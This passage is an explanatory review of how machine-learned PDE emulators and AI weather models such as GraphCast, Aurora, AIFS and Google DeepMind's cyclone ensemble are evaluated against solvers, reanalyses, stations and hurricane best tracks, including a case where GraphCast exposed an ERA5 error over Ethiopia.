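$$\xi^{[t]} = \frac{\text{average error of the emulator after } t \text{ steps}}{\text{average error of the coarse solver after } t \text{ steps}}$$

with both errors measured against the better reference. A perfect copy of the solver has a ratio of 1. A ratio of 0.8 means that the emulator's error is 20% smaller than the solver's.

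### A wave on a grid

Their simplest example is a substance carried along by a steady flow. Its concentration forms a wave, which should move without changing shape. The coarse solver stores the concentration $u_i$ at each grid point $i$ and updates it with an implicit upwind scheme:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = u_i^{\text{old}} - C\,\big(u_i^{\text{new}} - u_{i-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Here $C$ is the number of grid cells the flow covers in one step. "Upwind" means the scheme uses the neighbour on the side the flow comes from. "Implicit" means unknown new values appear on both sides of the equation, so the program has to solve for all the points together. Implicit schemes remain stable with long time steps, but this one flattens waves as they move, especially short ones.

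The emulator has only two adjustable numbers:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \theta_0\,u_i^{\text{old}} + \theta_1\,u_{i-1}^{\text{old}}$$

Koehler and Thuerey fit the emulator's two parameters, $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, to the solver's output for waves of one length, then test the emulator on other lengths. The fit is exact because two parameters are enough to match the height and position of one wave after a step. If the flow covers half a cell per step and the training waves are 100 cells long, their formulas give $\theta_0 = 0.5005$ and $\theta_1 = 0.4985$. The table shows how much of a wave's height remains after one step, which should be 100%.

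| Length of the wave | Coarse solver | Emulator | Superiority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells (training) | 99.85% | 99.85% | 1.00 |
| 20 cells | 96.5% | 98.7% | 0.38 |
| 10 cells | 88.2% | 95.0% | 0.42 |
| 5 cells | 70.1% | 80.8% | 0.64 |

At 100 cells the solver is nearly right, so the emulator learns from good labels. As the waves get shorter, the solver's error grows in a way that the emulator's two-parameter formula cannot reproduce. The emulator also flattens short waves, but less than the solver does.

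The fitted numbers are very close to 0.5 and 0.5, the coefficients of the explicit upwind scheme. This standard method computes each new value only from old ones. Koehler and Thuerey gave the emulator the same form, so fitting it more or less reproduced the scheme. When they use the explicit scheme as the baseline, the emulator's advantage almost disappears for time steps short enough to keep that scheme stable.

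The result also depends on the training waves. If the same emulator were fitted to 10-cell waves, where the solver's labels are poor, it would damp a 100-cell wave by 7.5% at every step, about 50 times as much as the solver does. If the labels come from the explicit scheme, the fit recovers that scheme and the ratio is 1 everywhere.

Koehler and Thuerey also trained the emulator on mixtures of waves and tested it on a pattern with five waves across the grid.

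| Number of waves across the grid in training | Superiority ratio after one step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.72 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.87 |
| 1 to 7 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 20 | 2.30 |

Training on a wider range of cases, which added short waves, made the emulator less accurate, presumably because the short waves had the least accurate labels. An emulator trained only on the easiest pattern was the most accurate on the harder one.

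Some solvers are less accurate on long waves than on short ones. For the Poisson equation, which gives the electric potential around a set of charges, the coarse solver was an iterative one that stopped early. Such solvers converge quickly on the fine detail and slowly on the broad pattern, and the emulator was mostly more accurate than the solver on waves longer than the training waves. In each example, the emulator learned from cases where the labels were accurate, and its form let it apply what it had learned to cases where they were not.

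### Neural networks and shock waves

Koehler and Thuerey then replaced the two-parameter formula with neural networks of about 30,000 parameters, which have more capacity to learn the solver's errors. On the steady flow, with the same kind of wave in training and test, nearly every type of network was no more accurate than the solver on the first step but was more accurate after several. Training makes a network closely imitate one solver step, but the small differences that remain can make errors build up more slowly over many steps. When the test patterns also contained shorter waves than the training patterns, only a plain convolutional network, which computes each new value from nearby cells, kept this advantage.

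The ratio also depends on the network's reach, meaning how far from each cell it takes input. When the flow covered three cells per step, a reach of four cells gave a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps, and a reach of eleven gave 0.82. A reach of one cell gave 3.6, because the incoming flow started outside the network's reach. According to Koehler and Thuerey, the result was weaker at eleven cells than at four because the extra capacity lets the network learn more of the solver's unphysical behaviour.

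Their hardest test uses the Burgers equation,

$$u_t = \nu\,u_{xx} - u\,u_x$$

in which subscripts stand for derivatives in time $t$ and position $x$, and $u$ is both the height of the wave and the speed at which it moves. High parts catch up with low parts ahead of them, and a smooth wave steepens into a shock, a near-vertical front. The term with $\nu$ smooths the front a little. To take a step, an implicit solver needs the new speeds before it has computed them, so it guesses, solves, and repeats with the improved speeds. The coarse solver makes only one pass, using the old speeds, and its shocks travel at the wrong speed. The reference solver repeats until the answer settles.

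The networks saw 500 examples of a single step, all from smooth starting waves on a 60-point grid. Koehler and Thuerey then ran them forward for up to 20 steps, through the formation of shocks that had never appeared in training. These are the median ratios over 30 training runs:

| Network | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated ResNet | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
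| Plain convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| UNet | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.68 |

The dilated ResNet, a convolutional network that skips cells to cover a wider area, had about a third less error than the solver. The UNet, which processes the wave at several resolutions, was more accurate than the solver only until step 7. The transformer, which has no built-in assumption that neighbouring points are related, was less accurate than the solver from the second step on.

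The reason is probably similar to the one for the simple wave. One pass is nearly enough while the wave is smooth, so the training labels were good. The coarse solver's worst errors come when the shock forms. A network built around local interactions can apply what it learned on smooth waves to steep ones. This explanation is a hypothesis for the Burgers networks, but Koehler and Thuerey derived the result exactly for the two-parameter model.

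The advantage shrinks quickly as the labels improve. With one pass per step in the training solver, the UNet's best ratio was 0.85. With two passes it was 0.97, and with three the UNet was never more accurate than the solver. The solver's error is the denominator of the ratio and more passes reduce it, so the higher ratios don't mean that better labels made the UNet less accurate.

Koehler and Thuerey don't present superiority as the normal outcome, and they cite a study by Mohan and colleagues in which networks learned the numerical artefacts in their training data. Koehler and Thuerey's coarse and fine solvers work from the same equations, so their networks overcame only numerical error, and the experiments could not test whether networks can also overcome errors in the equations.

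### What a shared benchmark would have reported

If the coarse solver had also supplied the test answers, the ranking would have been reversed. For the 20-cell wave in the first table, a perfect copy of the coarse solver would have had zero error, the emulator would have been off by 2.2 percentage points, and the exact solution would have ranked last, off by 3.5 points.

*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, a 2026 doctoral thesis by Köhler (the same person as Koehler), traces the problem to the number of roles a solver can have in one experiment. It can produce the training data, serve as the reference, and be the baseline for judging the emulator. It can also run inside the training loop, or be the classical method that the network's design resembles. By default, a single solver fills the first three roles. This is hard to change with a published dataset, because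 users usually get the files without the program that made them and so can't produce a finer reference. Köhler recommends that benchmarks supply the data generator instead. This is practical for standard equations, because generating the data takes little computing, but there is no finer version of ERA5 to generate.

### A false warm patch over Ethiopia

Christensen and colleagues found by accident, while studying GraphCast's mistakes, that ERA5 was too warm on some mornings in the Ethiopian Highlands. They started GraphCast from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016, ran it for one six-hour step, and compared its two-metre temperature with ERA5's. On about 7% of dates, GraphCast's forecast for 06:00 UTC was up to 5 K colder than ERA5 in a patch about 1,000 km across. The patch appeared on one morning, was gone the next, and came back a day or two later. It rarely appeared at other times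 of day.

Separate plots of ERA5 and GraphCast showed that ERA5 jumped on the dates when the two disagreed and GraphCast did not, although GraphCast had seemed the obvious source of the discrepancy. ECMWF's operational system showed the same pattern. Its analysis jumped, while the short IFS forecast that went into the analysis stayed close to GraphCast's prediction.

ERA5 could still have been right if some brief kind of weather warmed the highlands on those mornings and both forecasting models missed it. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked for other traces of it. Cloud, rain, evaporation, humidity and radiation in ERA5 were no different on the affected dates, and the temperatures of the ground surface and the air higher up did not jump. Real warming of 5 K across an area that size would be unlikely to leave the ground and the air above unchanged.

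The ECMWF members of the team then found the cause, in the separate step that ERA5 uses for two-metre temperature. This step, called two-dimensional optimal interpolation, works roughly as follows:

1. It takes the short forecast for 06:00 and reads off the temperature at each weather station, with a correction of 4.5 K per kilometre for any difference between the station's real altitude and that of the simulator's smoothed terrain.
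2. It subtracts this from the station's reading, and rejects the reading if the two differ by more than 7.5 K.
3. It corrects the forecast at each grid point with a weighted sum of the differences at the 50 nearest stations, giving distant stations less weight.

If a station has no reading for 06:00 UTC, the program uses the nearest one within three hours, or the later one if two are equally near. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often has no reading at 06:00 UTC (9 a.m. local time) but has one at 09:00 UTC (noon). The program then compares a noon reading with a 9 a.m. forecast. Many of these stations also report at 03:00 UTC, but the program still uses the later reading, so the error is always warm.

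On most days the temperature rises enough during the morning for the 7.5 K limit to catch the mistake, but on days with a smaller rise the mistake can get through. Suppose the true temperature at nine is 18 °C and the forecast is right. If the stations read 26 °C at noon, the program rejects them and the record stays at 18 °C, but if they read 25 °C, it accepts them. With the error sizes that ERA5 assumes, a single station would then raise the record by 2.5 K, and four stations close together would raise it by 4.8 K. The program treats the stations' errors as independent, so it counts four stations with the same reporting habit as strong evidence.

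Too few nearby stations report on time to outweigh them. The program typically has 20 to 30 readings for an area of about 700 by 700 km, and a station's influence falls off slowly, to about a third at 420 km. ECMWF already knew of a similar weakness in Australia. *Low frequency variability and trends in surface air temperature and humidity* (Simmons, Hersbach and colleagues, 2021) reported that the scheme handles Australian stations poorly, and that many of their readings are for non-standard times.

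For Addis Ababa, ERA5's own uncertainty estimates, which come from the spread of ten parallel analyses, were only slightly higher on the dates when ERA5 and GraphCast disagreed most. On the tenth of dates with the largest disagreement, the typical disagreement was 3.0 K, but the typical spread was only 0.51 K, compared with about 0.45 K on the other dates.

### Why GraphCast did not copy the error

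All three test years fell within GraphCast's training data, which ran from 1979 to 2017, so the false warm mornings were among its labels. Christensen and colleagues chose these years partly to see how GraphCast handled behaviour it had been trained on. A network that had memorised its labels would have reproduced the false warm mornings, so these years were a stricter check for copying than new years would have been. The test doesn't measure how well GraphCast forecasts weather outside its training data.

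To predict 06:00, GraphCast receives ERA5's states for midnight and 18:00 the evening before. Neither contains the stations' reporting schedule or the noon temperature that will decide whether a reading slips under the limit. From the model's side the error is therefore mostly noise, and training on squared error averages noise. If the true temperature is $T$ and a share $p$ of otherwise similar mornings has a label that is too warm by $\Delta$, the best single prediction is

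$$(1-p)\,T + p\,(T+\Delta) = T + p\,\Delta$$

GraphCast should therefore be slightly too warm every morning rather than very wrong on a few mornings. If $p$ is 7% and $\Delta$ is 5 K, the shift would be 0.35 K.

Christensen and colleagues left out the affected dates, averaged GraphCast's error over a box of six degrees by six, and measured 0.14 K. The first estimate is too high for two reasons. First, the 5 K difference is the peak in the middle of the patch. The average over the box is nearer 3 K, which lowers the expected shift to 0.21 K. Second, the false mornings were rarer in much of the training period, making up 8.0% of dates in 1980, 3.6% in 1990, 0.5% in 2000, 2.7% in 2010 and 7.2% in 2014–16. If the average was around 4%, the expected shift is 0.12 K. This is close to the measured value, but the figures are too rough to expect such close agreement.

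The measured shift could still have another cause. Only about 1% of land areas of the same size had a warmer bias, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But GraphCast has a slight cold bias over land on average, and about 9% of areas had a cold bias of at least 0.14 K, so an error of this size is not unusual.

When GraphCast started from a morning state that was about 3 K too warm, its forecasts six hours later were 0.15 K too cold on average, compared with 0.045 K when the starting state was sound. The starting error had therefore shifted the forecast by only about 0.1 K, in the opposite direction. This is consistent with GraphCast having learned to discount a warm 06:00 reading over Ethiopia and overcorrecting slightly.

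Christensen and colleagues take this as a hint that GraphCast detected that the false readings were inconsistent with the rest of the atmosphere. That is plausible for forecasts that start from a false reading, because the input also includes the air above, which doesn't match the reading. For forecasts of 06:00, simple averaging is enough to explain the result. In fact, the error was more likely on days with a small rise in temperature, so a model that could predict those days would have lowered its training error by predicting some of the false warmth.

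### What settles a disagreement

In both cases, a disagreement between a learned model and its training data revealed a possible error, and further evidence showed which was right. For the shock waves, that evidence was a solver run to convergence, and for Ethiopia it was the times at which stations sent their reports. Christensen and colleagues recommend routinely using short forecasts from learned models to find faults in reanalyses. Their maps for 1980 and 1990 contain many other patches of disagreement that nobody has yet explained, some of which may well be due to errors in GraphCast.

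When a ten-day GraphCast forecast drifts away from ERA5, the error may come from the starting state or from GraphCast itself. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) found that adjusting only the starting state, only the model, or both in various proportions brought the forecast back towards ERA5 about equally well, so a good fit could not show which had caused the error.

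In earlier work, adjusted starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average, but the same states cut the error of Pangu-Weather, another learned model, by at most 21%. Most of the adjustment had evidently compensated for errors in GraphCast rather than in the starting state. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted only GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average improvements fell from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the accepted changes were closer to real corrections of the starting state.

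However, Pangu-Weather is not a fully independent check, because it was also trained on ERA5. Vonich and Hakim scored both models' forecasts against ERA5 too, so a change that brought both forecasts closer to an error in ERA5 would have counted as an improvement.

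## Checking AI weather models against stations, balloons and storm records

Researchers have often started ERA5-trained weather models from ERA5 data and then scored the forecasts against ERA5. Vonich and Hakim did this, as did Luo and colleagues in their study of Oklahoma tornadoes. WeatherBench 2's *Headline scorecards (2020)*, from Google Research, compare operational models with ECMWF's analysis and all other models with ERA5, so most models are scored against the reference data they are most closely related to.

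*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) objects that scoring forecasts against the dataset a learned model was trained on unfairly favours that model, because physics-based models were not designed to reproduce that dataset's estimate of the atmosphere. Ramavajjala and Mitra, who work at the forecasting company Excarta, made a longer case in 2023. Part of their argument applies to any forecast scored against an analysis. The analysis contains the simulator's own previous short forecast, so that forecast is scored partly against itself.

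In the earlier example of a weighted average, a short forecast gave 20 °C, a station read 22.5 °C, and the analysis came out at 20.9 °C. If the station was right, the forecast missed by 2.5 K, but its error against the analysis is only 0.9 K. Another forecast of exactly 22.5 °C would have an error of 1.6 K against the analysis and would rank lower, even though it was correct. This effect is strongest in the first day or so, before the forecast and the later analyses diverge.

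Ramavajjala and Mitra's other objections are specific to ERA5. Its midnight states use observations made up to nine hours later, and its simulator's errors affect both training and testing. They compare this to robotics, where engineers know that a controller trained in simulation may fail on a real machine. They argue that learned models should be scored against observations as well as analyses, because forecasting centres already score their simulators this way and most people want to know the weather at a particular place.

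### From a grid to a thermometer

Most learned models predict temperatures at grid points about 28 km apart, and weather stations are almost never exactly at one. Evaluators usually estimate the forecast at a station by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding points. For example, a station might be 40% of the way from the western points to the eastern ones and 25% of the way from the southern points to the northern ones. If the forecast is 20 °C in the southwest, 21 °C in the southeast, 18 °C in the northwest and 19 °C in the northeast, the interpolated temperature at the station is 19.9 °C.

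1. Along the southern edge, the forecast at the station's longitude is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 21 = 20.4 °C. Along the northern edge it is 18.4 °C.
2. Between the two edges, it is 0.75 × 20.4 + 0.25 × 18.4 = 19.9 °C.
3. The model's smoothed terrain is 900 m high at this spot, but the station stands in a valley at 500 m. At 4.5 K per kilometre, the rate that ERA5 uses for its stations, the forecast needs another 1.8 K, which makes 21.7 °C.
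4. The thermometer reads 22.4 °C, so the forecast is 0.7 K too cold.

Without the height correction, the error would have been 2.5 K, most of it from the height difference. The correction is only an average, though, and it can move the forecast in the wrong direction on still winter nights, when cold air collects in valleys.

Stations also differ from grid boxes in ways other than height. *WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from station readings, describes a station on the Greek island of Skyros that recorded 44.0 °C on 26 July 2023, when ERA5's maximum for the same place was 31.6 °C. Over a fortnight that included that day, ERA5's temperature there mostly varied by less than 3 °C between night and day, while the station's often varied by more than 10 °C. The paper attributes the gap to the islands, the terrain and the nearby sea. A maximum of 31.6 °C may be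 reasonable for a grid box that is largely water, but it is no use to people on the island.

This mismatch affects scores in a fairly predictable way. Let $e$ be a forecast's typical (root-mean-square) error for the grid box and $m$ the typical error from the mismatch and the instrument. If the two are unrelated, the score against the station is

$$S = \sqrt{e^2+m^2}$$

When $m$ is 1.5 K, a model with a true error of 1.0 K scores 1.80 K, and one with a true error of 1.2 K scores 1.92 K. The better model's true error is 17% lower, but its score is only 6% lower. Station checks therefore understate the differences between models. Given enough readings, they should still rank the models correctly, which a score against a simulator can't guarantee. The exception is a model that has learned the mismatch from station readings, because it forecasts for the station's location rather than the whole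 grid box.

Stations also send in a good deal of nonsense. For the part of their benchmark that draws on a public archive, Jin and colleagues run automatic checks, including these:

- They remove readings beyond the world records, and pairs in which the dew point exceeds the temperature, which is physically very unlikely.
- They flag a station that repeats the same value for a day or more.
- They flag sudden jumps, but delete them only if another check agrees.
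- They compare each station with up to eight neighbours within 300 km and 500 m of altitude.
- They compare each station with ERA5 over a year and delete readings that lie far outside the usual range of differences.

The last check compares station readings with ERA5, so ERA5 influences a reference meant to be independent of it. When Typhoon Talim hit the Chinese city of Zhanjiang in July 2023, the pressure at a station there fell to about 975 hPa. ERA5's value was 10 hPa higher, so the check marked a correct reading as an error. An added rule restores a low reading at a coastal station if the pressure fell steadily before it and rose steadily after it. Ramavajjala and Mitra use a looser filter, which removes temperatures that differ from ERA5's by more than 20 °C. Filters like these could remove some of the extremes that ERA5 gets most wrong, which would make a model with the same errors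 look more accurate than it is.

Filtering can't remove every problem with station data. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) mention imperfect instruments, stations whose records change character partway through, and the uneven spread of stations. The uneven spread can affect how models rank. Of the 12,901 stations in *WeatherReal* that report temperature, many are in the United States, Europe and Japan, and very few are in central Africa or on the Tibetan Plateau. A plain average over stations is therefore a poor measure of accuracy in places with few of them. Models may also do worst in those places, since Ramavajjala and Mitra found that ERA5 itself is further from station temperatures in Asia and the global South.

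### Where the ranking changed

Ramavajjala and Mitra trained their own version of FourCastNet, an early learned model from Nvidia, and compared its forecasts for up to 48 hours with those of the IFS, using more than 700 million station readings from 2020. FourCastNet was clearly more accurate on temperature, dew point and wind when both models were checked against ERA5, but the two had nearly identical errors in every region when checked against the stations.

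The change of reference from ERA5 to stations may not explain the whole of the lost lead, because FourCastNet's starting state changed too. Downloading the IFS's own starting states would have taken too long, so the researchers started FourCastNet from a coarser version of ERA5, with a 63 km grid, to imitate the poorer data available in real time. This made its forecasts noticeably worse. The station mismatch would also have shrunk any lead that remained. The experiment shows that a lead against ERA5 can disappear in daily use, but not how much of FourCastNet's lead came from scoring it against the data it was trained on.

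ECMWF has made a cleaner comparison by scoring the same forecasts against both kinds of reference. The forecasts come from AIFS ENS, the ensemble version of its learned model, and from IFS ENS, the ensemble of its simulator. ECMWF reports in its newsletter that AIFS ENS can look less skilful than IFS ENS at short lead times when IFS analyses are the reference. Against stations and balloon soundings, this deficit is not visible. (Weather balloons carry a radiosonde, an instrument that radios back temperature, humidity and wind as it climbs, so they cover heights that no ground station can.)

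The example of the 20.9 °C analysis would lead us to expect this result. The IFS analysis leans towards the IFS's own short forecasts, so a rival that disagrees with them looks worse. Noise in the observations could also hide a small deficit, so the result doesn't prove that AIFS ENS was just as good on the first day.

Some of AIFS ENS's deficit high in the atmosphere seems to be real. Its temperature forecasts at 100 hPa, roughly 16 km up, are worse against both references, but by less against the balloons. Elsewhere it mostly does better, with improvements of up to 25% and more accurate two-metre temperatures at stations.

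### Where the ranking held

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues at ECMWF ran the first comparison that started a learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and the IFS from the same operational analysis. They used the analysis as the reference for upper-air pressure and temperature in the winter of 2022/23, and Pangu-Weather's errors were as low as those of the IFS from about the third day onwards. They checked two-metre temperature against European stations for that winter and the previous summer, and the results were similar. Pangu-Weather did well on average error, but its summer bias grew steadily with forecast length.

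The station measurements also showed errors common to both systems. On 22 February 2023 it was −29 °C at Sodankylä in Finland, and both forecasts were much too warm, by similar amounts. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues link the IFS's error to clear nights over snow, when the air near the ground gets colder than the simulator predicts.

They then tested whether each system could identify unusually hot or cold days at a station six days ahead. They defined "unusual" separately for each forecast system and for the observations, to keep a constant bias from affecting the results. The two systems did about equally well in winter. In summer Pangu-Weather did better, and the difference was statistically significant for moderately hot days, between the 75th and 90th percentiles. Someone using its raw temperatures would need to correct the bias first to get this benefit.

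*WeatherReal* has a later comparison, for 2023. It includes Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft, and MS-Point, a Microsoft system that corrects simulator forecasts using station readings. GFS is the American simulator. These are root-mean-square errors at stations, over forecasts of up to seven days:

| | Temperature | Wind speed | Sea-level pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Point | 2.26 K | 1.75 m/s | – |
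| Aurora | 2.42 K | 2.19 m/s | 2.94 hPa |
| IFS | 2.77 K | 2.25 m/s | 3.10 hPa |
| GFS | 3.17 K | 2.46 m/s | 3.48 hPa |

Aurora's temperature error is 13% lower than that of the IFS, its pressure error 5% lower and its wind error 3% lower. Jin and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, say that this agrees closely with Aurora's earlier results against ERA5. They call the ranking provisional because some models had no forecasts for part of the year, and they note that Aurora may have started from a slightly better analysis than the IFS did. But a second network, with more than 50,000 temperature stations concentrated in the United States and Europe, gave similar results, except that Aurora and the IFS did equally well on pressure until about day four.

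MS-Point's lead is the exception mentioned earlier. The model has learned how each station differs from its grid box, which helps people who live near the station but isn't evidence of a better simulation of the atmosphere. It relies on IFS forecasts that are 12 hours older than the ones in the table, so it is unlikely to have better information about the coming weather.

Aurora's advantage was less secure in the heat. In southeastern Europe in July 2023, its lead over the IFS nearly vanished for early-afternoon temperatures up to two days ahead, though it persisted at night. On the day of the 44.0 °C reading, 12-hour forecasts from both systems had errors in much the same places as ERA5. Jin and colleagues suspect either Aurora's training data or the IFS analysis it started from. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because ERA5 and that analysis come from versions of the same simulator.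 Using either of them as the reference would have hidden most of the error. (How learned models handle record-breaking heat in general is in dispute.)

More recent results for AIFS come from *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which compares Google's newest weather model, a competitor, with AIFS ENS on real-time data from 1 July to 11 August 2026. Training ended on 30 June, so none of the test weather was in the training data. The comparison uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with what happened and equals the absolute error when there is only one forecast. For wind speed at stations, WeatherNext 3's ordinary gridded forecasts scored 5% better than its competitors' forecasts. A separate output made for stations had substantially lower error than AIFS ENS for temperature and humidity.

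Rain gauges provide a check on rainfall forecasts, for which ERA5 is a poor reference. Against gauges, the learned ensemble WeatherNext 3 had much lower errors than AIFS ENS, also learned, which in turn did better than both the physics-based IFS ENS and Google's previous model. Google's developers ran this test on their own model. It covered only six weeks, and they warn against reading much into the smaller differences.

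Scoring forecasts against observations doesn't remove every advantage of learned models. Training on squared error smooths their forecasts, which also improves their squared-error scores against thermometer readings. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* counts this as a second unfair advantage, because physics-based models do not optimise any particular score. Jin and colleagues think the smoothing probably helps Aurora in longer forecasts. Brocker et al. (2026) consider it unclear how far established methods of checking forecasts need to change for AI models.

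Most of these comparisons also test models at a single point in time, and the models change quickly. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* is a public leaderboard that scores AI and physics-based models every day, with standard measures and open software. Live scoring has a major advantage over tests on past years because nobody can train or tune a model on weather that hasn't happened yet. The choice of reference still matters, though, because scoring against an analysis would favour the system that helped to produce it.

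### The Indian monsoon

The rains in India are hard to forecast, and ERA5 has less observational data there than in Europe. In *MAUSAM*, Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025) tested seven learned models in India, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and AIFS. They compared temperature and wind forecasts for 2022 with readings from 458 stations and with ERA5 and HRES.

The models' forecasts were generally closest to the data they were trained on. Most had their lowest errors against ERA5. Aurora, which was trained on 16 kinds of model output including HRES, had its lowest errors against HRES. GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and then briefly on HRES, and its forecasts were closest to ERA5 for the first day and to HRES after that. The choice between ERA5 and HRES as the reference therefore partly determines which model scores best.

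Errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. Stations would give larger errors even if ERA5 were perfect for every grid box. A forecast with an error of 1.5 K for the box and a mismatch of 1.3 K between the box and the station would score 1.98 K, or 32% more. So the gap alone doesn't show that benchmarks built on reanalysis can overstate skill, though Gupta and colleagues may be right to take it as a sign of this. The rankings are better evidence, since the mismatch affects all the models similarly. AIFS and Aurora had the lowest temperature errors at stations, FourCastNet and GraphCast were best for the east–west wind, and AIFS was best for the north–south wind.

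Mismatches in time can matter as much as mismatches in space. AIFS gives a forecast every six hours, including at 11:30 and 17:30 Delhi time. During the heatwave of May 2022, its values were 5 K below the highest temperatures there. Some of that shortfall must come from missing the hottest part of the day, which falls between those two times.

Gupta and colleagues compared GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast (a learned ensemble model from Google DeepMind) with India's network of rain gauges. All three models forecast slightly more rain over the season than the gauges recorded. The most likely cause is the gauges, which are sparse in places and catch too little rain when the wind is strong or drops splash out. A comparison with ERA5 can't confirm or rule this out, because ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India.

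The models also had too many days of light rain and too few with more than 50 mm. Gauges that catch too little rain can't explain the missing heavy days, because undercounting would mean the models' real shortfall is even larger. Averaging over a grid box flattens local downpours, which probably explains part of the shortfall. The models' mix of light and heavy days closely matched ERA5's, so they may well have inherited much of the problem from it.

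Gupta and colleagues found that the best rainfall model depended on the year. In 2024, GraphCast had the lowest errors one day ahead in all four regions they examined, while AIFS did better at longer range. In 2022, GraphCast was ahead at most ranges. They say it may take more seasons to decide between the two.

### Hurricane tracks and the 2025 season

Tropical cyclones were a clear weakness of the early learned models. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues compared Pangu-Weather and the IFS with the storm records for 2018, which contain 107 cyclones. They found 105 of these in the IFS and 95 in Pangu-Weather at the start of the forecasts, but only 86 in the IFS and 61 in Pangu-Weather after five days. Most of the storms missing only from Pangu-Weather were weak. For the storms found in both systems, the position errors were similar, but Pangu-Weather made the storms too weak.

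By 2025 a learned model was competing with human forecasters. For each cyclone in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues an official forecast every six hours of the centre's position and the strongest sustained wind up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", its final reconstruction of each storm. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which NHC used AI models in its daily work. One was Google DeepMind's ensemble, which, unlike Pangu-Weather, was also trained on records of past storms. NHC labels the ensemble's average forecast GDMI.

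NHC compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. These are the average errors in position for the Atlantic, converted to kilometres:

| Hours ahead | Forecasts | Official | Google DeepMind | IFS | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 193 | 38 | 36 | 41 | 50 |
| 24 | 170 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 |
| 48 | 135 | 91 | 77 | 121 | 146 |
| 72 | 103 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 |
| 96 | 78 | 211 | 207 | 234 | 410 |
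| 120 | 59 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 |

The Google DeepMind model had lower errors than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours. The difference was small at 12 hours but substantial at 60 and 72 hours, when the model's errors were 18% lower. Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecasts over this range, which understates the later results. At four days the two were nearly equal, and at five days the official forecast was slightly better. No other model in the comparison had lower errors than the official forecast at any range from 12 to 96 hours.

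This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The season had only 13 tropical storms, and the Google DeepMind model was not available for the first two, so the 103 three-day forecasts come from roughly 11 storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. If one storm supplied 10 of the 59 five-day forecasts and a model missed by an extra 200 km on each, the model's average error would rise by 34 km. That is nearly four times the difference in average error between the official forecast and the Google DeepMind model at that range.

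In a second sample, the eastern North Pacific, the official forecasts were slightly better up to 24 hours and the Google DeepMind model was better from 36 hours onwards. Over 66 forecasts at 96 hours, the model's average error was 105 km, compared with 144 km for the official forecasts. This was a strong baseline, since NHC's forecasts set accuracy records in that basin in 2025. With results from both basins, it is unlikely that one or two lucky storms explain the model's advantage.

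However, forecasters could consult the Google DeepMind model when it arrived on time, so the comparison does not fully separate their skill from the model's. The official errors might have been larger without it. NHC's comparison covers guidance that forecasters can have before they issue the official forecast. If a model's latest run finishes too late, NHC takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position.

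For the strength of the wind, the model and the forecasters were closer. Average errors in the Atlantic were:

| Hours ahead | Official | Google DeepMind | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 knots | 7.1 knots | 9.2 knots |
| 48 | 13.1 knots | 12.3 knots | 24.3 knots |
| 72 | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots | 29.6 knots |
| 120 | 20.4 knots | 21.9 knots | 35.3 knots |

The season was difficult, with three Category 5 hurricanes and many storms that strengthened very quickly. A simple statistical baseline, which uses only a storm's recent behaviour and the history of earlier storms, had an error of 22.9 knots at 48 hours. The IFS's error was slightly larger, so it showed no skill relative to this baseline. The Google DeepMind model's error was roughly half the IFS's. In the eastern North Pacific, its wind errors were about half a knot to three knots larger than those of the official forecasts at every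 range.

The best track is the closest to the truth in these comparisons, but it is a human estimate, which Cangialosi and colleagues describe as "subjectively smoothed". A hurricane's eye wobbles as it moves, and analysts deliberately leave out wobbles too short for a record with one position every six hours. They may know the centre of a strong hurricane very accurately at noon, yet the best track may put it 5 to 10 miles away or more, because the position at that moment was unrepresentative of the storm's overall path. This is one reason even the official estimate of a storm's current position has an error when measured against the best track.

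Smoothing in the best track could affect the 12-hour ranking. The Google DeepMind model leads there by only about 1.5 km, while the best track can differ from the observed centre by 8 to 16 km or more. An ensemble average also smooths out wobbles, so it may be closer to the best track than a forecast that follows the eye. At 72 hours the lead is 28 km, and smoothing is much less likely to account for it. The same centre produces both the best tracks and the official forecasts, so a tendency to overestimate or underestimate the winds in some storms could affect both.

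NHC makes these comparisons after a season ends. Its report on the 2025 season is dated 30 March 2026, so the 2026 figures will probably not appear until spring 2027.

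## The dispute over forecasts of record-breaking weather

Most weather forecast scores are averages over all kinds of weather, and record-breaking days are too rare to affect them much. Yet warnings matter most on these days, which may also be the hardest for a learned model to predict because its training data contain nothing as extreme for that place and season.

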